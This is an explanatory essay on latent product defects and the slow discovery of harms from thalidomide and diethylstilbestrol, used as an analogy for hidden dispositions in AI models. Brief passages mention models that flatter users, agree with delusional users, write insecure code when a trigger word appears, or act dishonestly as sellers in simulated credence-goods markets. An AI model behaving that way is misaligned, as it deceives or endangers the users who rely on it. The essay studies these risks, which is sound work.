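# Latent product defects with long discovery lags, and what they suggest about hidden dispositions in AI models

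## What a latent defect is and why its discovery takes time

A latent defect is a fault present in a product at the time of sale that ordinary inspection and early use do not reveal. The term is used in property and sales law, and Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of Law (1996), under *Latent Defect*, defines it as a defect "not discoverable by reasonable or customary inspection". Rot inside the wall of a newly painted house is a typical example. Some medicines and materials have had far more harmful defects. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused limb defects in children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone given to pregnant women, caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of their daughters. Asbestos, a mineral fibre used for insulation, causes cancer and lung scarring, and the painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks. All four were on sale for years before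 anyone publicly proved the harm.

A bad disposition in an AI model might go unnoticed for years, just as a product's harm can while the product sells well. A disposition is a model's tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions have not yet occurred. A glass on a shelf is fragile before anyone drops it. Similarly, a chatbot may tend to agree with delusional users, or to write insecure code when a request contains a particular word, before it encounters any such user or request. This tendency resembles a latent defect because it exists on the day of release. How close the resemblance is depends on why defects in ordinary products took so long to discover. Part of the reason is what buyers can judge for themselves, and much of the rest is statistical.

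### What a buyer can judge

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only after use. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. Car repair is the usual example, because a driver whose car runs again still cannot tell whether it needed the new engine part or a five-minute adjustment.

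Buyers who find a wine bad can stop buying it, but they may remain satisfied with a poor credence good because they can't judge its quality even after using it. The prospect of losing repeat business therefore does much less to discourage selling one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family, which suggests how much the buyer's ignorance matters.

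One product can have qualities of all three kinds. A person can read the price of a sleeping pill in the shop and learn by the next morning whether it works, but cannot tell from taking it whether it damages a fetus or slightly raises the risk of some disease in old age. Similarly, a chatbot's price is clear before use and the usefulness of an answer is often clear afterwards, but its dispositions may be credence properties. Each user sees only the replies to their own requests, under whatever conditions happened to arise, and seldom has anything to compare them with. Flattery can even make a user more satisfied with a worse answer.

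*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) had language models play the expert seller in a simulated market for credence goods. Honest behaviour increased only when the model was given explicit social preferences, and even a model with a stated aversion to unequal outcomes still often chose the cheap treatment after diagnosing a big problem. A customer in a real market could not easily see which objective the seller had given the model. That visibility seems to matter. *Three Ceilings* (2026) reports that, in experiments by Erlei in 2025, markets with AI between human sellers and human buyers did better than purely human ones under transparency rules, but the gains vanished under obfuscation. The size of the bill can also be a credence property. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the idea to language-model services that charge by the token (a word or piece of a word),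 since customers cannot easily check the count.

The fit is imperfect, though. In the economists' models, the seller is an expert who knows the truth and may exploit it, so the remedies, such as warranties or asking the mechanic for the old part, are meant for fraud. But the maker of a product with a latent defect may know no more about the defect than the buyer does. Also, a specialist with access to an AI model can test it in thousands of invented situations before release, and so may be able to examine a disposition that ordinary users cannot judge.

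### Four stages of delay

The discovery lag is the time from first sale to public proof that the product causes the harm. Injuries continue after that proof until somebody acts, so the whole wait includes the response too. It has four stages: onset delay, the accumulation of cases, attribution and response delay. The stages overlap, since some users fall ill while others are buying the product for the first time.

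Onset delay, which doctors call latency, is the time from a person's exposure until the harm appears in that person. Its length depends on the nature of the injury, and closer monitoring cannot shorten it. A patient who gets a rash within an hour of taking a tablet makes the connection unaided, but a patient who develops cancer decades after an exposure may never have noticed the exposure. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* begins with a British surgeon who died at 47 of mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane around the lungs, caused by asbestos dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under a London hospital. A long onset delay also means that more people are exposed before the first case appears. If a product gains 100,000 users a year and its harm takes ten years to appear, a million people will have used it by then.

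Cases then have to accumulate, because one case seldom convinces anyone. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has roughly a three-in-four chance of including no cases. A million users will include about a hundred, but if a different doctor sees each one, no doctor will notice a pattern. Rarity, slow sales and poor record-keeping all lengthen this stage. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, note that doctors unfamiliar with mesothelioma wrote other causes on death certificates, which delayed the discovery of its link with asbestos. Post-market surveillance, the organised search for harms after a product goes on sale, exists largely to bring scattered cases together.

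Attribution means showing that the product, and not something else, caused the harm. It is slow when the harm is common and has many other causes. It is also slow when researchers measure the wrong outcome, because counting unrelated injuries together can hide the one that the product causes. Green and colleagues describe a reanalysis of a birth-defect study in which the strength of the association changed by 50% when the analysts counted only limb defects instead of all malformations.

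Response delay is the time between having sufficient evidence of a defect and withdrawing, restricting or repairing the product. Financial interests, weak regulators and users' dependence on the product all lengthen it. Doubt about the evidence also lengthens it, and some of that doubt is honest. Observational studies can't rule out every unknown alternative cause, and Green and colleagues observe that critics often treat this mere possibility as a refutation, as some did with the studies linking smoking to lung cancer. They also quote Richard Smith, then editor of the *British Medical Journal*, as saying that whether a review of the evidence about passive smoking found harm depended mainly on whether its authors had financial ties to tobacco manufacturers.

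### Four dates

Histories of dangerous products often give a single year in which people "knew". That year can stand for any of four different events.

| Date | What happened | Why it is hard to fix |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Someone recorded a reasoned suspicion of the product | Hindsight picks it out from many suspicions that came to nothing |
| Sufficient evidence | The data in existence, published or not, would have persuaded an impartial expert | It is a judgement, and experts can disagree about it |
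| Public proof | Someone published evidence that settled the question for most specialists | Acceptance may build up over several studies |
| Withdrawal | A seller or regulator removed, restricted or repaired the product | Countries act at different times |

The discovery lag lasts until a defect is publicly proven, but the response delay starts as soon as there is sufficient evidence, so the two can overlap. If a company has the decisive data in its files for three years before anyone publishes them, those three years count towards both.

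Asbestos shows that the year of discovery can be ambiguous when a product does several kinds of harm, so each harm needs its own set of dates. Thomas Legge, Britain's former Chief Medical Inspector of Factories, wrote in 1934 that chances to discover and prevent asbestos disease "were badly missed". He was referring to the scarring disease of asbestos workers. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* recounts that industry representatives at a 1964 scientific conference in New York agreed that only an end to exposure would prevent the cancers asbestos causes. Many nations began to ban the material in the 1970s, and at least 67 had banned it entirely or almost entirely by 2020.

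### Tools for tying a harm to a product

Most attribution starts from the background rate, which is how often the same harm occurs in people who never used the product. Green and colleagues put the rate for birth defects of all kinds at 3–5% of live births. Among 1,000 babies whose mothers took a new drug, doctors should therefore expect 30 to 50 to have some defect even if the drug is harmless, and ten extra cases would be hard to notice. But ten cases of a defect that normally affects one baby in 100,000 would stand out. A signature harm is one so rare without the product that a handful of cases points to a cause.

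Relative risk is the rate of a harm among people exposed to something divided by the rate among people who weren't. In a hypothetical example from Green and colleagues, 40 of 100 people exposed to a substance fall ill within a year, as do 20 of 200 unexposed people. The rates are 40/100 = 0.4 and 20/200 = 0.1, so the relative risk is 4.0. A value of 1.0 would mean no difference. At the unexposed group's rate, ten of the 40 exposed people who fell ill would have done so anyway. If the substance is the cause, it accounts for the other 30, but we can't tell from the figures which 30. Epidemiologists can therefore establish that a product causes a disease in a population without being able to say that it caused the disease in any one patient.

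A high relative risk is easy to notice but can involve few victims. Suppose one product multiplies the rate of a disease by 50, and that disease normally affects 1 person in 100,000. Another product multiplies the rate of a different disease by 1.5, and that disease normally affects 1,000 people in 100,000. The first product adds 49 cases per 100,000 users and the second adds 500. The second injures about ten times as many people, but its victims look like everyone else with the disease.

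Chance can produce a difference between two groups or hide one. A confidence interval gives the range of relative risks that fit the data reasonably well. In another of Green and colleagues' examples, the relative risk is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 3.4. Because that range includes 1.0, researchers would call the result "not statistically significant". The range also includes a risk more than three times the normal one, so the result doesn't show that the product is safe, though many readers take it that way. Smaller studies give wider intervals, so a small study that finds no difference may have had little chance of detecting one.

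The figures can come from several kinds of study. In a cohort study, researchers follow people who were exposed and people who were not, and compare how many in each group fall ill. In one that began in 1950, researchers examined 3,400 uranium miners every three years and compared them with men from the same area who did not work in the mines. They found that radiation exposure was associated with lung cancer. A cohort study shows clearly whether the exposure or the disease came first, but it needs many people and often many years.

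In a case-control study, researchers start with people who have the disease (the cases), find similar people who do not (the controls), and compare what each group was exposed to in the past. Suppose 40 of 100 cases had used a product, compared with 20 of 100 controls. The odds of past use are 40/60 among the cases and 20/80 among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.7, which is close to the relative risk if the disease is rare. Case-control studies can need far fewer people than cohort studies. Green and colleagues say that detecting a doubling of a disease that normally affects one person in 100 takes 3,100 people per group in a cohort study and 177 per group in a case-control study. But case-control studies depend on records and memory, and the parents of a sick child may search their memories harder than other parents do.

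Both designs are open to confounding, in which another cause of the harm is more or less common among the exposed than among the unexposed. This can create a false link between the product and the harm, or hide a real one. Green and colleagues give the example of a study in which drinkers get emphysema, a lung disease, at twice the rate of non-drinkers. The invented figures below show how that could happen even if alcohol had no effect on the lungs.

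| | Smokers with emphysema | Non-smokers with emphysema | Everyone with emphysema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinkers | 30 of 300 | 2 of 100 | 32 of 400 |
| Non-drinkers | 10 of 100 | 6 of 300 | 16 of 400 |

Overall, the drinkers' rate is double that of the non-drinkers. But the rate is 10% among smokers and 2% among non-smokers, whether or not they drink. The overall rates differ because more of the drinkers in this example smoke. Researchers can make such a correction only for causes they have thought of and measured.

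A randomised trial also deals with the unmeasured causes. Participants are assigned at random to receive either the product or a dummy or alternative, so smokers, the elderly and people with bad hearts should be spread about evenly between the groups, and a later difference in illness probably comes from the product. Such trials would be unethical for most suspected poisons. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains that they are acceptable for a drug whose expected benefits seem to outweigh its risks, but that otherwise researchers can only observe people already exposed through work, habit or accident. Nobody could have assigned workers at random to breathe asbestos. Vioxx did go through randomised trials, and its link with heart disease appeared in them.

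## Thalidomide: a rare and visible injury that still took four years to explain

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in October 1957. In Germany it was sold without a prescription as Contergan, and the company advertised it as completely harmless. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, the drug was on sale in 46 countries by the late 1950s and sold almost as well as aspirin. Doctors found that it also relieved morning sickness, and gave it to pregnant women. More than 10,000 children had birth defects as a result. The best known defect is phocomelia, in which the long bones of an arm or leg are short or missing, so that a hand may grow almost directly from the shoulder. According to Vargesson's *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (2015), up to 40% of severely affected babies died in infancy.

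### From first sale to withdrawal

The first known victim of thalidomide was born without ears at Christmas 1956, before the drug was launched. Her father, a Grünenthal employee, had given samples to his pregnant wife. Ruthenberg (2016) points out in *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* that the connection between the drug and the injury was far from obvious at the time.

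The earliest reports of harm described nerve damage in adults. *The History of Thalidomide* (Botting, 2002) dates them to April 1959, when doctors and pharmacists began telling Grünenthal's representatives about users with cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. In October, a neurologist, Voss, who had found nerve damage in three patients after a year on Contergan, asked the company whether the drug could be responsible. Grünenthal answered that "no such side effects have come to our notice". In April 1960 its head of research, Heinrich Mückter, wrote in an internal memo that the company must do everything to avoid a prescription requirement, because so much of its turnover came from over-the-counter sales. Contergan brought in almost half of the company's turnover that year. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage, and Grünenthal moved to make the drug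 prescription-only.

Meanwhile, in 1959, a Munich gynaecologist, Weidenbach, described a baby with phocomelia of the arms and legs. He found no similar case in the German literature, or in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children going back to 1913. In September 1960 two doctors told a paediatric meeting about two severely malformed babies born on consecutive days in the same small town. A clinic in Krefeld that had seen four cases of limb deformity from 1950 to 1959 then saw 13 in ten months. By early 1961 this signature harm was clearly an epidemic in Germany. Grünenthal withdrew the drug at the end of November 1961.

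### Why nobody made the connection sooner

Thalidomide does its damage in a very short period. *English translations of 3 early German papers* (Newman, 2014) includes a 1965 study by Edelgard Nowack that placed this period between 34 and 50 days after the start of the last menstrual period, when many women do not yet know they are pregnant. A normal birth comes at about day 280, so seven and a half to eight months passed between taking the drug and seeing the injury. A woman who took thalidomide only later in pregnancy could have a child with normal limbs, which made the drug look harmless. Partly for this reason, Josef Warkany, then perhaps the leading expert on the causes of birth defects, still doubted in April 1962 that thalidomide caused the injuries.

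Few doctors saw both the exposure and the result. A German woman could buy Contergan without consulting a doctor, and the paediatrician who later examined her child had no record of the purchase. The neurologists who knew that the drug was toxic were treating different patients. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* lists poor communication between scientists and clinicians, and the lack of effective drug laws or oversight, among the reasons the country suffered so badly.

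There was also no register of birth defects to consult. Even in June 1962, when a British MP asked how many children thalidomide had injured, a health minister replied that counting deformed births would take a detailed search of hospital and other records, which she did not think justified (Hansard, 1962). A register would have needed to separate one kind of defect from another. *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) found the new malformations in 0.17% of Hamburg's newborns and no increase in other kinds. Those 17 extra cases per 10,000 births would have been easy to miss among the 400 or so babies who have some defect anyway, but hard to overlook in a count of only missing or shortened limbs.

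Thalidomide was even harder to identify because it had many names. It was sold as Distaval in Britain and Australia and as Kevadon in North America, and some products contained it without naming it prominently or at all. One was Grippex, a flu remedy that Grünenthal had sold since November 1956. Weidenbach did not establish until 1965 that the mother of his 1959 patient had taken Grippex. In Sweden, where the brands were Neurosedyn and Noxodyn, reports of the German withdrawal mentioned only Contergan, so doctors and patients did not recognise the danger. More than 100 Swedish children had phocomelia.

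Some investigators considered the right answer and then dropped it. In August 1961 the paediatrician Weicker had detailed histories of 20 cases, five of which mentioned Contergan. But someone had told him, wrongly, that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no phocomelia, so he reasonably ignored the link. In Australia, a sales manager for the drug's distributor also mistook a lack of reports for a sign of safety, asking how such an effect could have gone unnoticed for years in other countries.

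### Lenz's inquiry

Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, was certain by early 1961 that the malformations had a single cause. When he asked one affected family about new drugs, he received an account of the mother's diet and illnesses and a list of ten drugs that did not include Contergan. His questionnaires to parents and their doctors showed that about 20% of the mothers had taken thalidomide. This was weak evidence, because many mothers of healthy children might also have taken such a popular product.

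Reports that thalidomide could injure nerves helped Lenz identify it as the cause of the birth defects. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* recounts that on 11 November 1961 the mother of a girl born without arms told Lenz she had taken Contergan. The next day, another child's father told him he suspected the tablets because he had read that they could injure nerves. Lenz asked all the parents specifically about thalidomide, and half now reported it. One mother, Linde Schulte-Hillen, could not remember taking any at first, but then recalled that her whole family had taken a sedative after her father's funeral, when she was one month pregnant.

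The rise from a fifth to a half shows how poorly an open question works when the exposure was brief and seemed trivial. People forget a pill they took once, or don't think a sleeping aid they thought was harmless is worth listing. Asking about the product by name helps them remember, but an investigator has to suspect the product first. The news about nerve damage mattered so much because it gave investigators a reason to suspect the drug, even though it concerned a different injury.

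Naming the suspected drug can also lead people to report taking it when they never did, so the higher figure was not proof. Prescription records could help with both problems. A Scottish doctor, A. L. Speirs, questioned ten mothers of malformed babies and got vague or negative answers, and their doctors were no more helpful. According to Time's *Sleeping Pill Nightmare*, he then had the prescription records searched and found that eight of the ten had been taking Distaval and a ninth might have been. But records can also be incomplete. Nowack began with 945 files on children whose mothers said they had taken thalidomide, but only 82 had sufficiently complete and well-supported details of when the mothers took it.

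Comparison with healthy births removed most of the remaining doubt. The University of Pittsburgh gives figures from the main early studies. Lenz and Knapp found evidence of thalidomide use in 41 of 46 cases, but they had no control group. After hearing from Lenz, Weicker went back to his case histories and found such evidence in 34 of 50 cases and only 2 of 90 controls, an odds ratio of about 94. Better recall among the mothers of injured children could not plausibly explain so large a gap, especially since Speirs had found that many of them had forgotten taking the drug.

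Lenz had acted before those studies were complete. He telephoned Mückter on 15 November and wrote to the company the next day, arguing that it should not sell the drug without conclusive proof that it was safe. Within days he told a conference of paediatricians that he suspected a drug, but he did not name it. Grünenthal's representatives threatened legal consequences if he made false accusations, and on 24 November they offered only a warning label. Two days later the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* published the story, and within hours the company announced the withdrawal. It told the West German medical association that press reports had "undermined the basis of scientific discussion".

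### McBride's three deliveries

In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride reached the same conclusion five months earlier, with far fewer cases. EDSITEment's *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects*, an extract from a book by Jennifer Vanderbes, describes how he began using Distaval for morning sickness after a sales representative visited him in September 1960. In May 1961 he wrote to the distributor to praise it. By then he had delivered the first of three babies with malformed arms and blocked bowels. The second was born on 24 May and the third on 8 June. The hospital's superintendent had noticed that its malformation rate was three times the national average, and had been mapping the mothers' addresses in case a nuclear reactor was to blame. McBride checked his patients' cards and found that all three women had complained of nausea and that he had given each of them Distaval.

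McBride had prescribed the drug and delivered the babies himself, so he could make a comparison that was almost impossible for a German paediatrician. The risk was also very high. In a letter that *The Lancet* published on 16 December 1961, he reported multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy, while about 1.5% of babies in general have any congenital abnormality. At a rate of one in five, a doctor would expect three affected babies in only 15 exposed pregnancies. McBride did not state in the letter how many women his estimate was based on. His 1963 figures were more exact. Of 41 babies exposed in the first 16 weeks, 14 had limb defects, compared with 52 of 21,485 others, a relative risk of about 140.

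The hospital stopped using the drug in June, but the distributor's London office did not receive McBride's warning until 21 November. McBride also asked a pharmacology professor to test the drug on animals, but the professor thought the evidence was too weak to justify the cost.

### What Grünenthal tested

Grünenthal based its case for thalidomide's safety largely on the finding that very large doses did not kill mice. In a 1956 paper, its scientists reported that doses above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight were not fatal, while 300 milligrams per kilogram of the sedative phenobarbitone killed half the mice. They also gave thalidomide to four species for 30 days without apparent harm. But thalidomide barely dissolves in water, and they never measured how much of it reached the blood. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British distributor, suspected that the animals were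 not absorbing it. When he later gave mice a finely ground form in sugar solution, similar to one Grünenthal was selling for children, it was highly toxic.

The human trials had similar weaknesses. One covered 300 patients, with no placebo group and no stated length of treatment. Ruthenberg notes that the early trials were too short for long-term effects such as nerve damage to develop.

Botting states categorically that nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before it went on sale. Grünenthal maintains that its testing met the standards of the time, but Botting counters with the example of the tranquilliser meprobamate, whose developer reported in 1954 that he had fed it to rats, mated them and examined their young. According to Vargesson, the exact extent of Grünenthal's tests and the date when the company learned of the danger are still disputed.

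It is less certain that such a test would have exposed thalidomide. Somers gave the drug to pregnant rabbits after its withdrawal, and by April 1962 he had produced young with shortened forelegs. Botting, who writes in defence of animal experiments, concludes that the tests Britain introduced in the 1960s, on a rodent and the rabbit, would have caught it. But mice are much less sensitive, and in rats the drug more often killed the embryos than deformed them. Early researchers also got false negatives because thalidomide breaks down in some solutions, and because laboratory animals may eat deformed young before anyone sees them. A rat study of the meprobamate kind might have shown small litters and no malformed limbs, and a company eager to sell could have explained that away. If the company had chosen to test rabbits, the results would probably have stopped the drug.

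### Kelsey's questions

In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide. Approval was automatic if the agency did not respond within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, found deficiencies throughout the application and in several resubmissions. In February 1961 she learned about the nerve damage, and she asked for evidence that the drug was safe for the fetus because the company proposed it for insomnia in pregnancy.

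Kelsey had worked on malaria drugs during the Second World War and had seen that fetal rabbits could not break down quinine, although adult rabbits could. Richardson-Merrell had data only from late pregnancy. The company's medical director had written one of the supporting papers, which was published under an obstetrician's name. The company offered to state on the label that the effects in pregnancy were unknown, but Kelsey still refused to approve the drug. She knew nothing of the malformed children in Europe, but the law required the company to show that the drug was safe, so she did not need evidence of harm to refuse it.

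Despite her refusal, the company could still legally hand out samples. Over 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients. The FDA eventually counted 17 affected babies in the United States. US Thalidomide Survivors' *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US* reports that nine of the mothers had received American samples and eight said the drug came from abroad. It argues that the true number of affected babies is unknown.

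### New rules and reporting schemes

In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to give the FDA a detailed plan before testing it on people. Approvals of new drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year to 15.7 over the following decade, and critics complained of higher prices and lost medicines. Britain, which had not required independent review of new drugs, set up its Committee on the Safety of Drugs in June 1963.

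Modern drug-safety reporting also grew out of the disaster. The James Lind Library describes Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected side effects to regulators, and later studies that follow groups of patients prescribed a new drug. Anderson (2016), in *Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored*, examined three earlier British chances to improve drug safety, including a supposed forerunner of such reporting in 1893, and concluded that taking all three would probably not have prevented the disaster entirely. A scheme that collects suspicions would have helped McBride, but most German doctors who saw the injured babies did not suspect the drug and needed a way to pool reports of the malformations themselves.

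### The four dates

Nerve damage and birth defects have separate histories, although the first helped to reveal the second.

| Date | Nerve damage | Birth defects |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | April to October 1959, from doctors and pharmacists to Grünenthal | June 1961, from McBride to the Australian distributor |
| Sufficient evidence | Probably spring 1960, after Voss's conference talk prompted many similar reports | Mid-November 1961, when Lenz and Weicker compared cases |
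| Public proof | December 1960 to May 1961, as doctors published their cases | December 1961 to mid-1962, from McBride's letter to the larger studies |
| Withdrawal or restriction | Mid-1961, when Grünenthal sought prescription-only status | Late November 1961 in West Germany, later in some other countries |

When the evidence on birth defects became sufficient is debatable, since Weicker already had five suggestive histories in August. McBride's warning also looks more decisive in hindsight than it could have in June. He later claimed that another pregnancy drug, Debendox, caused malformations. UNSW Embryology's *William McBride* (2016) notes that he falsified data in that case and that researchers have since found no link.

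Thalidomide was withdrawn about four years after its launch, before the proof against it was published. Warkany later said the real proof was that the epidemic ended once the drug was gone. It could not end until the pregnancies already under way were over, and West Germany registered more than 900 new victims in 1962.

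## Diethylstilbestrol: a cancer that appeared in the next generation

In 1938, the biochemist Charles Dodds and his colleagues produced diethylstilbestrol (DES), the first synthetic oestrogen. Because it was cheap, potent and easy to take by mouth, doctors soon prescribed it for menopausal symptoms and other conditions. From the 1940s until 1971, they also gave it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the daughters born from those pregnancies developed clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a very rare cancer of the vagina or cervix, usually in their teens or twenties. DES therefore injured people who had never taken it, a little as a trait can spread from one AI model to another.

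Nobody knows how many women took DES during pregnancy, because manufacturers kept no records of who took their tablets and drugs of this type had dozens of names. Sestili's *Genital Tract Anomalies and Cancer in Females Exposed in Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* cites a 1974 estimate of between 500,000 and 2 million. Herbst's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment* (2015) puts the American total at 2 to 4 million. UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018) puts it at 4.8 million, with as many as 10 million worldwide.

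### The trial that found no benefit

The treatment was based on a theory that O. W. Smith and colleagues in Boston proposed in 1946. They thought complications such as premature birth happened because the placenta made too little oestrogen and progesterone, and that DES would stimulate it to make more. Their measurements seemed to confirm this, but Herbst reports that their test did not measure progesterone. Smith recommended starting with 5 milligrams a day in the sixth or seventh week of pregnancy and increasing the dose at intervals until the 35th.

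Researchers at the University of Chicago tested the treatment in a double-blind trial, in which neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking DES and who a placebo. Dieckmann (1953), in *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value*, reported on 840 women who took the drug on Smith's schedule and found that it did not prevent miscarriage. Hoover, Hyer and colleagues (2011), in *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*, count four trials in the early 1950s that found no evidence of benefit. *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* (1978), a reanalysis of the Chicago data, concluded that DES had increased miscarriages, premature births and deaths of newborns.

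Prescribing declined after the trials but did not stop. When Dieckmann presented his results, Smith replied that "we are convinced that it has reduced the complications of late pregnancy". According to *DES clinical experiment (prevention of late pregnancy complications), 1949*, doctors largely ignored the trial because Smith was an authority in the field. They could also reasonably object that the Chicago patients were ordinary pregnant women, while many of those in Boston had bled or miscarried before, so the drug might still have helped women at high risk. But UChicago Medicine quotes advertisements that recommended DES for "ALL pregnancies", including the ordinary ones in which the trial had found it useless.

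Doctors' experience could not correct the mistake. Many women who have bled or miscarried go on to have a healthy baby without treatment, so a doctor who had prescribed DES could credit the drug. The newborns also looked normal. Both the benefit and the harm were credence properties, meaning that the patient could not judge them even after taking the drug. Ten years after the trial, the National Academy of Sciences still rated DES "possibly effective". Heinonen (1972), in *Diethylstilbestrol in Pregnancy*, estimated that American women who had taken DES while pregnant probably still gave birth to 10,000 to 16,000 girls a year between 1960 and 1970.

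### Eight patients and 32 controls

Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston diagnosed vaginal adenocarcinoma in several patients aged 15 to 22. The hospital had never recorded this cancer in anyone so young. The gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and the pathologist Robert Scully collected the cases and spoke to the mothers. One mother said she had taken DES during pregnancy and wondered whether it was related to her daughter's illness.

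In *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971) tested her suspicion with a case-control study of eight patients, seven from their own hospital and one from elsewhere. For each patient, they found four healthy young women born in the same hospital as her within five days of her birth. They interviewed all 40 mothers about drugs, bleeding, earlier miscarriages, smoking and X-rays.

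| | Mother took DES | Mother did not take DES |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7 | 1 |
| Controls | 0 | 32 |

The odds ratio is infinite because no control had been exposed. UChicago Medicine's later account mistakenly gives one exposed control, but the odds ratio would still be (7/1) ÷ (1/31) = 217.

Even with only eight patients, the link between DES and the cancer was very unlikely to be due to chance. In seven of the eight groups of five, exactly one woman's mother had taken the drug. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, each of these seven women would have had a one-in-five chance of being the patient in her group. All seven were patients, and the probability of that happening by chance is (1/5)⁷, or one in 78,125. The published figure, from a different test, was less than one in 100,000.

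It is very unlikely that seven of eight unrelated mothers would have taken the same drug by chance. Heinonen found that 1.5% of pregnant women at the Boston Lying-In Hospital had taken DES. Use may have been more common when these patients were born, but even if one mother in ten had taken it, the chance of finding at least seven users among eight mothers would be about one in 1.4 million.

Doctors prescribed DES for bleeding during pregnancy and after earlier miscarriages. Some of the control mothers had also bled or miscarried, and both problems had a weaker association with the cancer than the drug did, so the problems themselves probably didn't cause it. Poor memory is even less likely to explain the association, because 28 of the 32 control mothers would have had to take DES and forget it for the controls to match the patients. A second study confirmed the association within four months.

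### A rare cancer in one city

According to the 1971 paper, the Boston Lying-In Hospital had treated 675 patients with DES, but its records showed only one young woman born between 1946 and 1951 with the cancer. Later estimates of the risk explain this puzzlingly low count. Herbst puts the risk at about one in 1,000 exposed daughters, with an average age at diagnosis of 19. If half of the 675 pregnancies produced girls, we would expect only a third of a case among them. Researchers who followed all those girls into adulthood would have had about a 70% chance of finding no cases.

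The risk was still far above the background rate. Hoover and colleagues followed 4,653 exposed women and found four clear-cell cancers, 39 times the 0.102 expected from national rates. The cancer was a signature harm, but somebody still had to see the cases together. Ten years after the discovery, researchers had collected fewer than 500 cases. If those patients had been spread evenly across the country, most gynaecologists would have seen none, and few would have seen more than one.

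Cases were probably most likely to cluster in Boston, because Smith and colleagues had developed the treatment there. The rate of DES exposure in pregnancies at the Boston Lying-In Hospital was 1.5%, the highest among the hospitals Heinonen studied. The rate across all 51,071 pregnancies in *Diethylstilbestrol in Pregnancy* was 0.42%.

The doctors also talked to each other. The epidemiologist Dick Clapp recalls Howard Ulfelder, who co-wrote the 1971 paper, saying that the real cluster was a group of doctors discussing their patients in a hospital lift, not the cancers. One had heard from a patient that her mother had taken DES, and the others then asked their own patients. It helped that the mothers remembered the drug, since a woman who took tablets for months because she feared losing her baby was more likely to recall them 20 years later than a woman who had taken one sleeping pill.

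### If the cancer had been a common one

Suppose that DES had instead caused one extra case of breast cancer per 1,000 daughters. About 22 in 1,000 of the unexposed women in Hoover and colleagues' study developed breast cancer between the ages of 40 and 55. The drug would have raised that to 23, a relative risk of about 1.05. No doctor would have noticed the extra patients. Asking patients about their mothers' medicines would hardly have helped, because if 1.5% of mothers took DES, about 15 of every 1,000 breast cancer patients would have been exposed even if the drug had no effect, and its effect would have added less than one more. A cohort study would have needed roughly 345,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have had to wait until about 1990 for daughters born in 1950 to turn 40.

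Researchers have spent decades trying to find out whether DES causes breast cancer in daughters. Hoover and colleagues reported it in 3.9% of exposed women aged 40 or over and 2.2% of unexposed women, which would be 17 extra cases per 1,000. But *Prenatal diethylstilbestrol exposure and cancer risk in women* (2017), a later analysis of the American women, found rates only 1.05 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.41). In *Cancer risk after in utero exposure to diethylstilbestrol* (2025), Boekel, Verloop and colleagues followed 12,249 exposed Dutch women and found 1.03 times the general population's rate (interval 0.96 to 1.11), and no excess compared with the women's unexposed sisters.

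A large effect on breast cancer now looks unlikely, but the Dutch data are still consistent with one extra case per 1,000. This question remains open more than 50 years after researchers identified the cause of the rare cancer from only eight patients.

### Later findings

Herbst and Scully set up a registry in 1971 to collect cases of clear-cell cancer, whether or not the patient's mother had taken DES. It had 91 cases by 1972 and about 700 by 2014. About two-thirds of the patients had a history of exposure, and 69% survived for at least 20 years. The registry helped to show that exposed daughters were much less likely to develop the cancer than was first feared. It also showed that the risk continued past youth, as the oldest exposed patient was 62 at diagnosis.

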